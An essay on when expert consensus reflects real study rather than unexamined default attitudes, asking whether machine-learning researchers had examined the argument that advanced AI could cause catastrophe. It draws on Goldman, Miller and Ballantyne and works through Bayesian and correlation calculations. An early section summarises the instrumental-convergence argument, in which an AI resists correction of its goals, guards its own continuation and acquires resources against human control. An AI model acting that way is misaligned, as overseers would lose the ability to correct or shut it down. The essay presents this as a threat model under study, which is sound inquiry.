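# Considered and unconsidered expert consensus, and whether AI researchers had examined the risk of catastrophe

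## The problem of experts asked about things they have not studied

An expert consensus is the agreement of most specialists in a field on some question. People who cannot check the specialists' reasoning rely on it every day, and they are usually right to. It becomes less reliable when a question sounds as if it belongs to a field but nobody in the field has studied it. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) illustrates this with a question someone might have asked in the early 1940s, whether there would ever be explosives thousands or millions of times more powerful than the existing ones. Lewis supposes that explosives experts would generally have said no. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, would have correctly said yes, but a sensible outsider would have asked the explosives experts.

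Lewis, a researcher on biological catastrophes who credits the example to Eric Drexler, cites no poll of wartime chemists, so the "no" is a guess. It is plausible, because an explosives chemist would have had good grounds for that answer. TNT and similar explosives release energy when the bonds between their atoms rearrange, and chemists knew roughly how much energy this can yield. They could have said with authority that no new compound would be a thousand times as powerful as TNT. But a fission bomb draws its energy from the atomic nucleus, and each kilogram that splits releases millions of times more. So the chemist would have had a sound answer to whether anyone could make a vastly better chemical explosive, but hardly any answer to the question he was asked, and he might never have noticed the difference.

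He could not easily have read up on it either. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts how, in the spring of 1939, a group of physicists who foresaw nuclear weapons tried together to restrict knowledge of chain reactions. Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) points out that scientists and engineers in many countries knew in advance what the technology might mean. But an outsider would not have thought of these people as explosives experts.

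People are experts only on particular questions, those where their training and work give them better access to the answer than a layperson has. The expert class for a question is the group whose training and work bear on it, and the wartime example depends on which group that was. Deference means adopting the experts' opinion in place of one's own reading of the arguments. Epistemic modesty is the view that one's belief should follow the balance of opinion among peers and experts, with one's own view counting as one among many. Lewis and Habryka took contrasting positions on modesty before an audience in San Francisco in 2018. Lewis defends a strong form of it, and his rule of thumb is to find the plausible expert class, believe whatever it converges on, and have little confidence in any answer if it does not converge.

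He raises the explosives case as a problem for his own rule, which gives "no" or "yes" depending on which group the outsider picks. To fix this, he suggests checking whether any explosives experts changed their minds after talking to the physicists, and what a third party with access to both groups decided. He observes that the American and German governments sided with the physicists. This is a good test for a historian, but an ordinary person in 1942 could not have used it, because the governments kept their bomb work secret. Philosophers call the general question of whom to trust the novice/expert problem. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that the usual criteria for identifying an expert almost always fail people when they are at a loss.

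The two imagined answers reflect two ways of forming an opinion. A considered verdict is an opinion held after meeting the strongest arguments and evidence on a question and being able to answer them. A default attitude is a specialist's opinion on a question they have not studied, drawn from general outlook, habit or colleagues. One person can hold both kinds within a single field. In another of Lewis's examples, public health experts usually know a great deal about the effects of smoking and much less about the effects of nicotine. Default attitudes are often correct. A chemist who dismissed every proposal for a miracle explosive in the 1930s would have been right in all but one case.

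### The claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe

The same uncertainty applies to what machine-learning researchers, who build AI systems that learn from data, thought before 2023 about the danger of their own subject. The basic argument for worry starts from the possibility that engineers will one day build an AI system that plans and solves problems better than people do in most domains, and that chooses its actions by how well they serve some goal. Nobody knows how to specify a goal that covers everything people care about, or how to be sure that a machine has adopted it. This difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend is called the alignment problem. Greater intelligence would not by itself correct a bad goal, because skill at achieving goals is separate from the choice of goals. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and controls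 more resources, so systems with very different goals would seek both, a claim called instrumental convergence. People would be an obstacle, because they can switch machines off and need the same resources. If the system were capable enough to prevail, the result could be an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the concern about AI catastrophe to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter and would then leave human intelligence far behind. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources.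 Readers sometimes overlook that he defined these drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so careful designers might counteract them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made the wider case for concern in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press book. He was already complaining about default attitudes when he opened his 2006 draft with the warning that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it".

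Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the argument its most careful early form. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources.

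The reasoning for the first two is that an agent whose goal lies in the future is more likely to reach it if the agent still exists then and still has the same goal. So if its makers discover a mistake in the goal, the system may have reason to stop them from correcting it. Modest goals do not obviously help. An agent that sets out to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then go on acquiring resources to keep checking that there are 32, if the checking did not require giving up anything it cared about.

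Bostrom hedged his argument in the 2012 paper. He wrote that someone might arrange things so that promoting human welfare is the agent's best way of reaching its goal, that the presence of rival agents complicates the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands, and that his argument "indicates a danger". His book *Superintelligence* (2014) made a stronger claim, quoted by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who has used decision theory to test the thesis: "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe." A researcher could accept the 2012 paper and reject that sentence, so when anyone reports that AI researchers accepted or rejected "the argument", it matters which version they had in mind.

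Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, described the alignment problem in the field's own terms, unlike Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who did not build AI systems for a living. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) considers a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Such a system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, suppose two quantities share a fixed budget, so that *x* + *y* = 10, and the objective is to maximise *x* alone. The best solution is *x* = 10 and *y* = 0. If *y* stands for something people need, the optimiser removes all of it, without malice, because nobody wrote it into the objective. *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, published by AI Impacts, reproduces his short version of the argument, in which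 he adds that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to ensure its own continued existence and to acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task."

### Why machine-learning researchers looked like the people to ask

The obvious next step for a layperson who met these claims around 2014 was to find out what people who build AI thought of them. These people knew how the systems worked and where they failed, they held the professorships and industry jobs, and the claims appeared to be about their own product. Such credentials visibly influenced readers. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) of Russell's *Human Compatible*, the reviewer valued the book partly as an "artifact", proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. *Superintelligence* had filled that role before, but less well, because its author was a philosophy professor.

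Survey researchers have defined experts in the same way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (Field, 2025) surveyed people who had published machine-learning papers and some safety researchers, and counted people as experts if they had graduate coursework in machine learning or at least a year of professional work in it. Those are reasonable criteria for knowledge of machine learning, but a person can meet them without ever having studied whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

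Whether that matters depends on how close the two questions are. Like the chemist, the AI researcher knows existing systems in detail, but the claim is about systems that do not exist yet. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thought the gap was wide. In *AI Timelines*, he wrote about when transformative AI would arrive, a narrower question than whether it would be dangerous, and held that such topics "simply have no 'field' of experts devoted to studying them." He thought asking only AI developers to forecast AI was similar to asking solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change, because they have part of the picture but forecasting is different from building things.

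The comparison with 1942 also fails because the Manhattan Project physicists had measurements, while nobody warning of AI catastrophe in 2012 did. Bostrom and Omohundro had an argument about hypothetical systems. There was also no second group of experts whose authority plainly exceeded that of the machine-learning researchers. The closest was the small group working full-time on AI safety, most of whom had joined because they were already worried. That is a selection effect, a pattern produced by who enters a group. Lewis gives the parallel case of philosophy, where most philosophers are atheists but most philosophers of religion are theists, and it is far from clear which of them an outsider should follow on the existence of God. The explosives example therefore shows that the obvious experts can be the wrong ones to consult, but it gives no reason to think that they were wrong about AI.

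In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a doctoral student who researched these risks found no satisfactory way for an outsider to choose among the views of AI safety researchers (self-selected and perhaps biased), AI researchers more broadly, and knowledgeable people in general. The student put the chance of a catastrophic outcome, given human-level AI, somewhere between 0.1% and 95%.

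### What is in dispute

Some people hold that the field dismissed the claim without examining it. The doctoral student remarked that the critics' writing often made clear they had not carefully considered the arguments they were attacking, sometimes loudly. Karnofsky noted signs that AI researchers were not "thinking too hard" even about when powerful AI would arrive. If that is right, the scepticism of the 2000s and 2010s was a default attitude among experts, and it should not have been very reassuring.

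Others reply that declining to examine a claim can itself be a judgement. Scientists get more proposals than they can study, so they use what they know to sort them quickly. A physicist can reasonably reject a design for a perpetual-motion machine without reading it. But the physicist can name the law that the machine would break, and it still has to be established whether sceptical AI researchers had a comparable reason for dismissing the risk. Karnofsky considered the possibility that the people with devastating counterarguments found the whole subject too silly to answer. Part of the blame also falls on him and his colleagues. He admitted that when they first took their ideas about AI and this century to researchers and economists, they could not state the case clearly enough to give anyone a fair chance to refute it.

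Another reply is that AI researchers never dismissed the risk. The 2010 edition of Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook already reported Marvin Minsky's speculation that an AI set to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build computers for the task. In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands signed it, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, according to Slashdot's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. These facts make it hard to call the field unanimous, but they are weaker evidence of what researchers thought about extinction, since someone who found the catastrophe argument absurd could still sign a letter asking that AI systems do what people want.

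The year 2023 is a natural dividing line because in May, as Field recounts, many of the most notable figures in AI signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After that, researchers could hardly avoid the claim that AI might cause extinction, and their stated estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranged from Roman Yampolskiy's 99% to Yann LeCun's effectively zero. Disagreement that wide rules out a consensus now, but it does not show what anyone's earlier opinion was based on.

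Several kinds of evidence can help in judging expert opinion on things the experts have not studied. Past cases in which scientists rejected an idea they had not studied give some idea of how often such rejections are right, though people remember the embarrassing ones best. Published criticism can also be checked for whether it states the opposing argument accurately and replies to its premises. For example, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University research blog, summarises Omohundro's paper as a claim about AIs "of the kind we already have", while the paper's abstract concerns "sufficiently advanced" ones. The blogger had come across the paper through a Vox article, ten years after its publication. One blog post proves nothing about a profession, but the same mistake across a large body of criticism would suggest that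 the critics had not studied the argument.

The stability of survey answers is better evidence of whether experts have considered a question than the average answer is. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by rewording a question without changing its meaning, and large framing effects suggest that respondents are making up an opinion on the spot. Surveys can also compare how well people know the arguments with how worried they are, but selection effects make any link hard to interpret, since people may study the arguments because they are already worried, and this is as plausible as becoming worried through study. Interviews can record how researchers respond when they encounter the argument, and those who later changed their minds can report what their earlier view was based on, though their memories may be unreliable.

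The most direct test is to show experts the arguments and measure how much their views change. Lewis reports Pablo Stafforini's suggestion that a contrarian and a sceptic settle such disputes by paying an expert to read the contrarian's case, with whoever wrongly predicted the expert's reaction covering the fee. An expert who has already considered the case should barely change their view. One with only a default attitude might change it a lot, or might read the case for the first time and find it as weak as expected.

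## What makes a field's opinion considered

If an expert is paid to read a contrarian's case and doesn't change their mind, an outsider can't tell from that alone whether the expert thought it through years ago or is just stubborn. It helps to split "considered" into conditions that can be checked separately. The experts should have encountered the arguments on the question in their strongest form, have the skills the question requires, have formed their views at least partly independently of one another, and be ready to change those views if the evidence changes.

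### How the conditions come apart

The fact that most of a field has heard of an argument is little evidence that the field has considered it. Members of a congregation whose preacher attacks the theory of evolution every Sunday might have heard hundreds of times that living things share ancestors. But they haven't considered the argument if they heard only a caricature of it, have no training in biology, and took their opinion from the preacher and would keep it whatever fossils were found.

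Jurors in a patent trial hear a stronger version of each side's technical case than most engineers ever will, because both companies hire the best advocates and witnesses they can afford. But the jurors may understand hardly any of it, follow a confident foreman, and never think about the subject again.

People can disagree about which version of an argument is strongest. Bostrom gave two versions, and the cautious one from 2012 is harder to refute and would still matter if true, so it is the one an expert should have encountered.

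Skill is the condition that outsiders most easily mistake for all the others. Suppose a department of statisticians could find the error in a badly analysed drug trial in an afternoon, but none of them opens the paper because the head of department remarked at lunch that the manufacturer is disreputable. They go on repeating the remark even after a regulator publishes the full data. They are qualified to judge the trial, but they have not used their skill to do so.

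If a pollster asked a thousand strangers in different towns whether a ten-kilogram iron ball falls much faster than a one-kilogram one, many would probably say yes. Each would have drawn the answer from a lifetime of watching stones and leaves fall. They have never heard the argument against it, few of them could assess it, and they would say yes again next year because nobody is going to show them the experiment. The sociologist Steve Fuller calls this an accidental consensus, in which each person reaches the same belief alone and for private reasons. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), agrees with Fuller that such a consensus cannot rest on knowledge, because even when it is right it could easily have been wrong.

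First-year students who believe everything in their textbook will change their minds when a new edition reflects new evidence. But they have not encountered opposing arguments, could not judge them, and all rely on the same source.

One person's verdict can be considered without meeting all five conditions. Independence applies only to groups, and it affects how much weight their agreement deserves. Readiness to change matters after someone forms an opinion, because a considered opinion can stop being considered. The experts need not be right. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne writes in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) that Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken, because he had enough of the relevant evidence and the skill to evaluate it.

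### Judging experts from outside

Much of the recent discussion of how laypeople should judge experts goes back to Alvin Goldman, who asked in *Experts* (2001) how a novice who stays a novice can reasonably trust one expert over a rival. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* notes that the novice could in principle assess either the issue or the people. Goldman chose the people because the experts know so much more about the issue. He listed five kinds of evidence: the rivals' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of them (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

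Novices usually cannot check an expert's premises, but Goldman thought they could learn something from the course of a debate. If one expert rebuts all of her rival's evidence and the rival never rebuts hers, she probably knows more. He warned that polish and quick replies are poor indicators, since coached witnesses have both. The test requires both sides to have prepared a case, though. On a question that a field never studied, only the contrarians have offered arguments. The field may be silent because nobody has an answer or because nobody thought the claim worth examining, but a novice who applied the test mechanically would side with the contrarians either way.

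Goldman's definition of expertise handles this situation better. He distinguishes the primary questions that a field's researchers want to answer from secondary questions about what evidence and arguments exist and what prominent researchers think of them. Someone who knows the secondary questions thoroughly is an expert in a weak sense, even if their own conclusions are wrong. By that standard, a field can have many experts but none on a particular question, because nobody in it knows the arguments about that question. Credentials don't reveal this, since they certify mastery of what the teachers already thought important.

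Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence of which experts to trust. Only specialists can say in 2000 whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day can check. Mechanics and doctors also prove themselves this way, by repeatedly recommending repairs or treatments that work. Nobody has such a record for an unprecedented event, and a good record on related questions helps only if the skills carry over.

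Evidence of experts' interests is available even when nobody has studied the question. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who found that 38% of non-profit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. The drug researchers had data that limited what they could conclude. Without data, experts' interests alone can determine their answer, but pointing this out does not show which answer is true.

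Goldman also made the independence condition precise. Suppose that expert X believes a hypothesis H and expert Y agrees. Y's agreement adds something only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Expert Y's agreement with expert X is independent only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Disciples who believe whatever their guru believes fail this test, however many there are. So do followers who agree only 40% of the time, if they are no more likely to agree when the guru is right. Y can pass by running a separate experiment, or by listening to X's reasons, thinking of objections that X never considered, and finding that the objections fail. Experts can therefore be independent without working in isolation, as long as they read each other critically.

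Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful about laypeople. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) she argued, using global warming as her example, that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can judge which scientists to trust. In her account, the layperson ranks people by how close their training and current research are to the question, looks for signs of dishonesty such as conflicts of interest, and checks whether they answer criticism. It counts against people if they keep repeating a publicly refuted claim without replying to the refutation. The layperson then looks for a consensus among the trustworthy experts.

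Anderson's approach adds conduct in argument to Goldman's list, and it works well for climate science, where thousands of researchers study the question at issue. Where there are no such researchers, the ranking still puts the leaders of the nearest discipline at the top. Anderson's signs of irresponsibility would not disqualify them either, because a specialist who has never written about a question has never misrepresented an opponent or dodged a refutation on it.

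Miller asks when shared knowledge is the best explanation for agreement among experts. Experts may agree by luck, as when someone reads the right time off a broken watch. They may share a bias, or the available evidence may mislead them all. Or they may agree only in public. Miller cites John Beatty's example of a 1956 report on atomic radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences, in which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would take over the subject if geneticists looked divided, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. The geneticists had considered the question, but their report did not reflect what each of them had concluded.

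To rule out such explanations, Miller sets three conditions, each a matter of degree. The parties should share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. The agreement should rest on varied lines of evidence that all seem to support the same conclusion, and it should be socially diverse. To show why social diversity matters in addition to varied evidence, he imagines that many kinds of study have found passive smoking harmless, and that an outsider then learns that tobacco companies paid for all of them. The evidence still looks varied, but the funding now explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

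Miller also shows that a large, mixed group can agree without knowing anything. Aviezer Tucker had argued that people with different biases would hardly ever converge. Miller replied that this is true only if converging means unanimity. If each of 100 people is 95% likely to hold some belief, there is about a 0.6% chance that all 100 hold it, but about a 99% chance that at least 90 do.

An unstudied question rightly fails Miller's conditions, since there are no lines of evidence to converge. But a question studied with funding from tobacco companies fails them too, so an outsider learns only that the agreement is not evidence in itself. Miller stresses that the consensus view may still be true. The conditions also have a loophole, because Miller requires only that the evidence *appear* to agree, meaning that members are not ignoring or suppressing evidence that seems to contradict them. A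 field that never looked could meet this requirement because it has no contrary evidence to ignore. Miller returned to the question of how to recognise shared knowledge in practice in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024).

Ballantyne comes closest to the problem of the default attitude. He calls it epistemic trespassing when competent people pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C against cancer and colds. Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, sometimes a very narrow one, and an expert as someone with enough evidence to answer them reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. People can therefore trespass within their own department.

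He thinks this happens constantly, because many questions are "hybridized", meaning that they need evidence or skills from several fields. Explaining the mass extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, for example, requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Some neuroscientists have announced that free will is an illusion, and the philosopher Al Mele learned enough of their science to see how it bore on the philosophical debate. Ballantyne says that most scientists and philosophers who work on free will have made no comparable effort. A question can be hybridized even when only one field is working on it. Whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe looks like a hybridized question, since a good answer seems to need machine learning, some theory of how goal-directed agents behave, and some knowledge of how institutions handle dangerous technology.

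An epistemic trespasser normally judges questions in someone else's field, and the remedy is to consult that field's experts. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, hold that trespassing can be justified more often than most philosophers allow, provided the trespasser has a refined sense of how and to whom to defer. By deferring they mean taking other people's opinions and the shape of the debate very seriously, which does not require adopting the experts' view. If nobody has studied the question, there is no debate to take seriously, and the most natural advice left is Ballantyne's remark that outsiders may investigate a question even when they should not hold confident opinions about it. *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* argues instead that the wrong lies in abusing an expert's authority over novices who cannot check the expert's claims. That analysis fits an unstudied question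 rather well. A machine-learning professor who calls a risk absurd over lunch does little harm, but the same remark to a newspaper carries the authority of the professor's other work.

### Absent expertise and mistaken expertise

Lewis distinguishes two ways experts can disappoint. One is a surprising absence of expertise, where a topic is important enough that specialists should have studied it thoroughly, but for some reason they have not. His example is public-health experts, who know smoking well and nicotine poorly. They studied smoking because it kills people, and most of their subjects took in nicotine in the same smoke as the tar. A doctor who answers a question about nicotine alone using knowledge of cigarettes is giving a default attitude, even though the topic sounds like part of the doctor's expertise.

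A surprising error of expertise is a more serious charge. It means that experts studied the question, but something about how people become experts, or what rewards them, pushed them away from the truth. Lewis's example is that belief in God strongly predicts which philosophers think free will is incompatible with determinism. Anyone confident that religious belief is irrational could discount the religious philosophers, but Lewis adds that the rest would still be far from unanimous.

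To show that experts never examined a question, a critic need not claim anything about their motives. To show that they examined it and got it wrong, the critic has to explain why competent people made the mistake, and why the critic is free of the same fault. Lewis observes that most crackpots have a story about why the mainstream rejects them. Even proof that the experts did not look does not make the critic the best person to ask. A few specialists in neighbouring fields probably do know about nicotine, and catching up with them may take considerable work.

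Lewis suspects that he may be the world's leading expert on one of his own research topics, how much ill health and early death a doctor prevents over a career, because hardly anyone else has studied it. He therefore checks his estimate against the view of more distant experts, who agree that medical practice played a minor part in improving human health. He also asks himself whether many reasonable people would agree with him if they studied the matter, and says that this makes him less confident.

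### Hard cases

In most of science a few people study each question and the rest trust them. On Goldman's inequality, the followers' agreement may add no evidence. Miller objects that large groups reach better-supported results because their members divide the work and rely on each other. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. It could fail, for example, when followers choose their leaders with care, because their choice is then evidence that the leaders are reliable. It seems fair to call such a field's opinion about as considered as that of the few who did the work, as long as their colleagues would hear of a serious mistake. The danger is a field in which everyone assumes that someone else has checked. Asking people to name who has checked exposes this quickly. By contrast, an oceanographer who does not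 study clouds can say which climate scientists do.

Other questions were settled early and not seriously reopened for decades. Miller describes how, for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. In 1954 a prominent researcher named Palmer had published a paper that seemed to refute the rival theory, that bacteria were responsible. Proponents of the bacterial theory had less status, accepted physiology suggested that nothing could live in so much acid, and drug companies had little reason to welcome a cure that took a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium and cured himself with antibiotics to support the bacterial theory, and in 2005 he and Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize.

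Palmer's own view was arguably considered, since he had tested the rival theory. A gastroenterologist who learned in 1975 that acid causes ulcers had only Palmer's verdict at third hand. An old verdict deserves trust to the extent that later work would have exposed a mistake in it. Physicists have not reopened the conservation of energy for a long time, but engineers rely on it every time they design an engine and would notice if it failed. Doctors who gave antacids to ulcer patients, however, saw an illness that needed continuous treatment, which is what the mistaken theory led them to expect.

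An expert may also have read the arguments, but with contempt. Ballantyne admits that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks, but dismisses their claims because he does not think these amount to a reliable method. A blogger on LessWrong, in *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, objected that this convinces only those who already think astrology worthless, and that one could dismiss religion or critical theory in the same way. The objection is sound against the dismissal on its own. But astrologers make predictions that anyone can check in the way Goldman describes, so a sceptic can also test their claims. Where nobody can check a method's results yet, a sceptic has to address the argument itself.

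Someone who holds an argument in contempt can still have a considered opinion of it if they can state it accurately and say which premise fails. A mathematician may despise a crank's proof and still find the error in it. But contempt makes it more likely that the person considered only a weak version of the argument. Philosophers of religion, including atheists, complain that the biologist Richard Dawkins attacks straw men when he writes about God. If they are right, he has read about the question without engaging with the strongest arguments for God's existence.

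A considered verdict can also become unconsidered if the person who holds it ignores new evidence. Suppose a physicist in 1937 studied whether anyone could build a nuclear bomb, and concluded that there was no known way to release the energy. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, and by the next spring physicists had found that the process releases extra neutrons, which could split further atoms. The verdict would have remained considered, whether or not it was right, if the physicist had read those papers and explained why a bomb was still out of reach. Merely repeating the 1937 conclusion would have turned it into a default attitude, even though holding it would have felt the same. The same can happen to an opinion about AI that someone formed carefully from an older generation of systems.

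### Signs an outsider can observe

Nobody can directly observe what an expert has thought about, so the conditions have to be judged from behaviour. One sign is a willingness to admit ignorance. Skipper (2020), in *The Humility Heuristic*, claims that an adviser who asserts *p* deserves more trust after admitting ignorance about something else, *q*. In symbols, P(p | Tp & Hq) > P(p | Tp), where Tp means that the adviser asserts *p* and Hq that the adviser admits not knowing whether *q*. The proof starts from the fact that the chance that an assertion is false equals the chance that the adviser would make it if *p* were false, times the chance that *p* is false, divided by the chance that the adviser would make it at all. People who admit ignorance are usually less prone to false assertions, so after the admission the adviser is less likely to assert *p* if it is false. If the admission does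 not also make *p* less likely or the assertion rarer, the chance of error must fall.

Skipper gives the example of a foreign minister who tells reporters she lacks the evidence to say whether another country has weapons of mass destruction, then answers a policy question with a firm yes. Her earlier admission makes the yes slightly more credible. Such an admission is a weaker guarantee from people who say "I don't know" to almost everything, since they assert less in general.

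The other signs have no proof behind them, and all of them can mislead.

- People in the field have published on this exact question and have answered each other's objections. An outsider who relies on this will miss work that nobody published, such as the bomb research of 1942, and may give too much weight to a literature written only by people who were already worried.
- Critics show engagement, which means that they state the opposing argument accurately and reply to its premises. Someone who did all this in conversation leaves no trace, and a fluent writer can copy a good reply without understanding it.
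- Critics drop an objection, or defend it, once someone has answered it. Repeating an objection is reasonable if the answer was bad, and a novice often cannot tell.
- Specialists who rely on colleagues can name them, and the colleagues turn out to have studied the question. This does not reveal a bias that the colleagues share.
- The agreement includes people with different employers, training and backgrounds. Several unrelated pressures can still push them all the same way, as happened with ulcers.
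- Specialists give the same answer when a pollster rewords the question. So does a person who has memorised a slogan.
- Specialists sometimes say that they do not know. Some say it to avoid an awkward subject, and an expert who really has settled the question has no reason to.
- Some members of the field have changed their minds and can name the evidence that moved them. Fashion produces converts as well, and a field that was right from the beginning may have none to show.
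- The field has a good record of predictions on neighbouring questions. The explosives chemists would have had an excellent one.

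## How much weight an unexamined opinion deserves

An expert's rejection of a claim counts against it only so far as the expert would have been less likely to reject it had it been true. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes this exact. If C is the claim and R is the event that an expert rejects it, then

P(C | R) = P(R | C) × P(C) / [P(R | C) × P(C) + P(R | not C) × P(not C)].

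P(C) is the probability of the claim before the expert speaks, and P(R | C) is the chance that the expert would reject the claim if it were true.

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and experts who have considered claims of this kind reject 10% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true and 900 are false. The experts reject 10 of the true ones and 810 of the false ones. Only 10 of the 820 rejected claims are true, so a rejection lowers the probability from 10% to about 1.2%.

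Now suppose the experts have only a default attitude, and reject 85% of the true claims and 95% of the false ones because both kinds sound strange to them. Out of 100 true claims and 900 false ones, they reject 85 true claims and 855 false ones. About 9% of the rejected claims are true, compared with 10% of all the claims, so a rejection barely changes the probability that a claim is true.

These percentages are invented, but the conclusion depends mainly on the ratio between them. An expert who has considered a claim is nine times as likely to reject it if it is false as if it is true, while an expert with the default attitude is almost equally likely to reject it either way. Their track records would still look similar, because most of the claims are false. The experts who considered the claims judge 900 of the 1,000 correctly, and the others judge 870 correctly. Someone who rejected every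 claim without reading it would also get 900 right, but his rejections would be no evidence that a particular claim was false.

An outsider usually doesn't know whether an expert has considered the claim. If there is a 20% chance that the expert has, the chance of a rejection is 70% if the claim is true (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 85%) and 94% if it is false. One rejection then lowers the probability that the claim is true from 10% to about 7.6%. If the chance that the expert has considered the claim is 50%, the probability falls to about 5.4%, and if it is 80%, to about 3%. The calculation assumes that experts are as likely to study a false claim as a true one. If good arguments tend to attract study, the lack of study counts slightly against this claim.

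When an expert has never studied a strange claim, an inclination to believe it is stronger evidence than an inclination to reject it, since on these numbers the acceptance would raise a 10% probability to 25%. Showing that a rejection was a default attitude can only return an outsider to their original estimate. If the claim deserved 10% before anyone asked the experts, it deserves at most about 10% after someone has discredited their answer.

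### A hundred experts can count as two

Experts' default attitudes are not independent, because they come from things the experts share, like textbooks, teachers and lunchtime conversation. If they were independent, about twenty of them would weigh as much as one considered rejection, and a hundred would lower the claim's probability from 10% to about one in 600,000. Goldman's test shows whether a second expert's agreement adds anything, and a formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of how much.

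Suppose *n* experts each make an estimate, their errors all have variance *v*, and each pair of errors has correlation *r*. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the experts always make the same mistake. The variance of their average is then *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. The average of *m* independent estimates would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

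So 100 experts at *r* = 0.5 are worth 100/50.5, or about two independent ones. Recruiting more would add almost nothing, because as *n* grows the result approaches 1/*r*, which is two. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a milder example, in which a thousand voters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent ones. The average of a hundred independent guesses at the number of sweets in a jar typically has a tenth of one person's error, but at *r* = 0.5 averaging reduces the error only by a factor of about 1.4.

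The idea is old in the study of decisions. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out how many independent sources a set of dependent ones is equivalent to, and found that the difference between the two numbers can be very large. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile, but notes that the level of agreement between experts varies a great deal between fields.

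The correlation *r* in the formula is between errors, so agreement on a correct answer, such as mathematicians' agreement that 17 is prime, doesn't make experts count as fewer independent votes. Measuring *r* therefore requires questions with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports such a measurement for nine language models from seven families, which answered questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each model was wrong on roughly a third of the questions, and they were wrong on the same ones so often that the nine were worth about two independent votes. By the formula, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44. No one can make the same measurement for experts' opinions on an unprecedented event, so any value of *r* for machine-learning researchers and AI catastrophe is a guess.

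If a hundred default rejections count as only two independent default rejections, they lower the claim's probability from 10% to about 8%. Two independent considered rejections would lower it to about 0.14%. I think it is nearly right for an outsider to look for two people who have studied the question and ignore the other hundred.

 

Considered verdicts also share sources, though, since people who study a question read the same few papers.

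The formula describes how tightly the average opinion clusters, but *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) warns that this does not settle how accurate a majority is. Suppose that with probability *r* all the experts copy one opinion, and otherwise each decides alone, so that every pair has correlation *r*. If a hundred experts with default attitudes all reject a claim at *r* = 0.5, the likeliest explanation is that they copied, and the claim's probability falls only to about 9%, as it would if one expert had rejected it. *Odds Law* gives the general condition: a large enough majority still reaches the truth when shared influences merely add noise, but adding people does not remove the error if those influences sometimes make most of the group more likely to be wrong than right. The explosives chemists were in the second position, because their shared training led all of them to think about chemical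 bonds.

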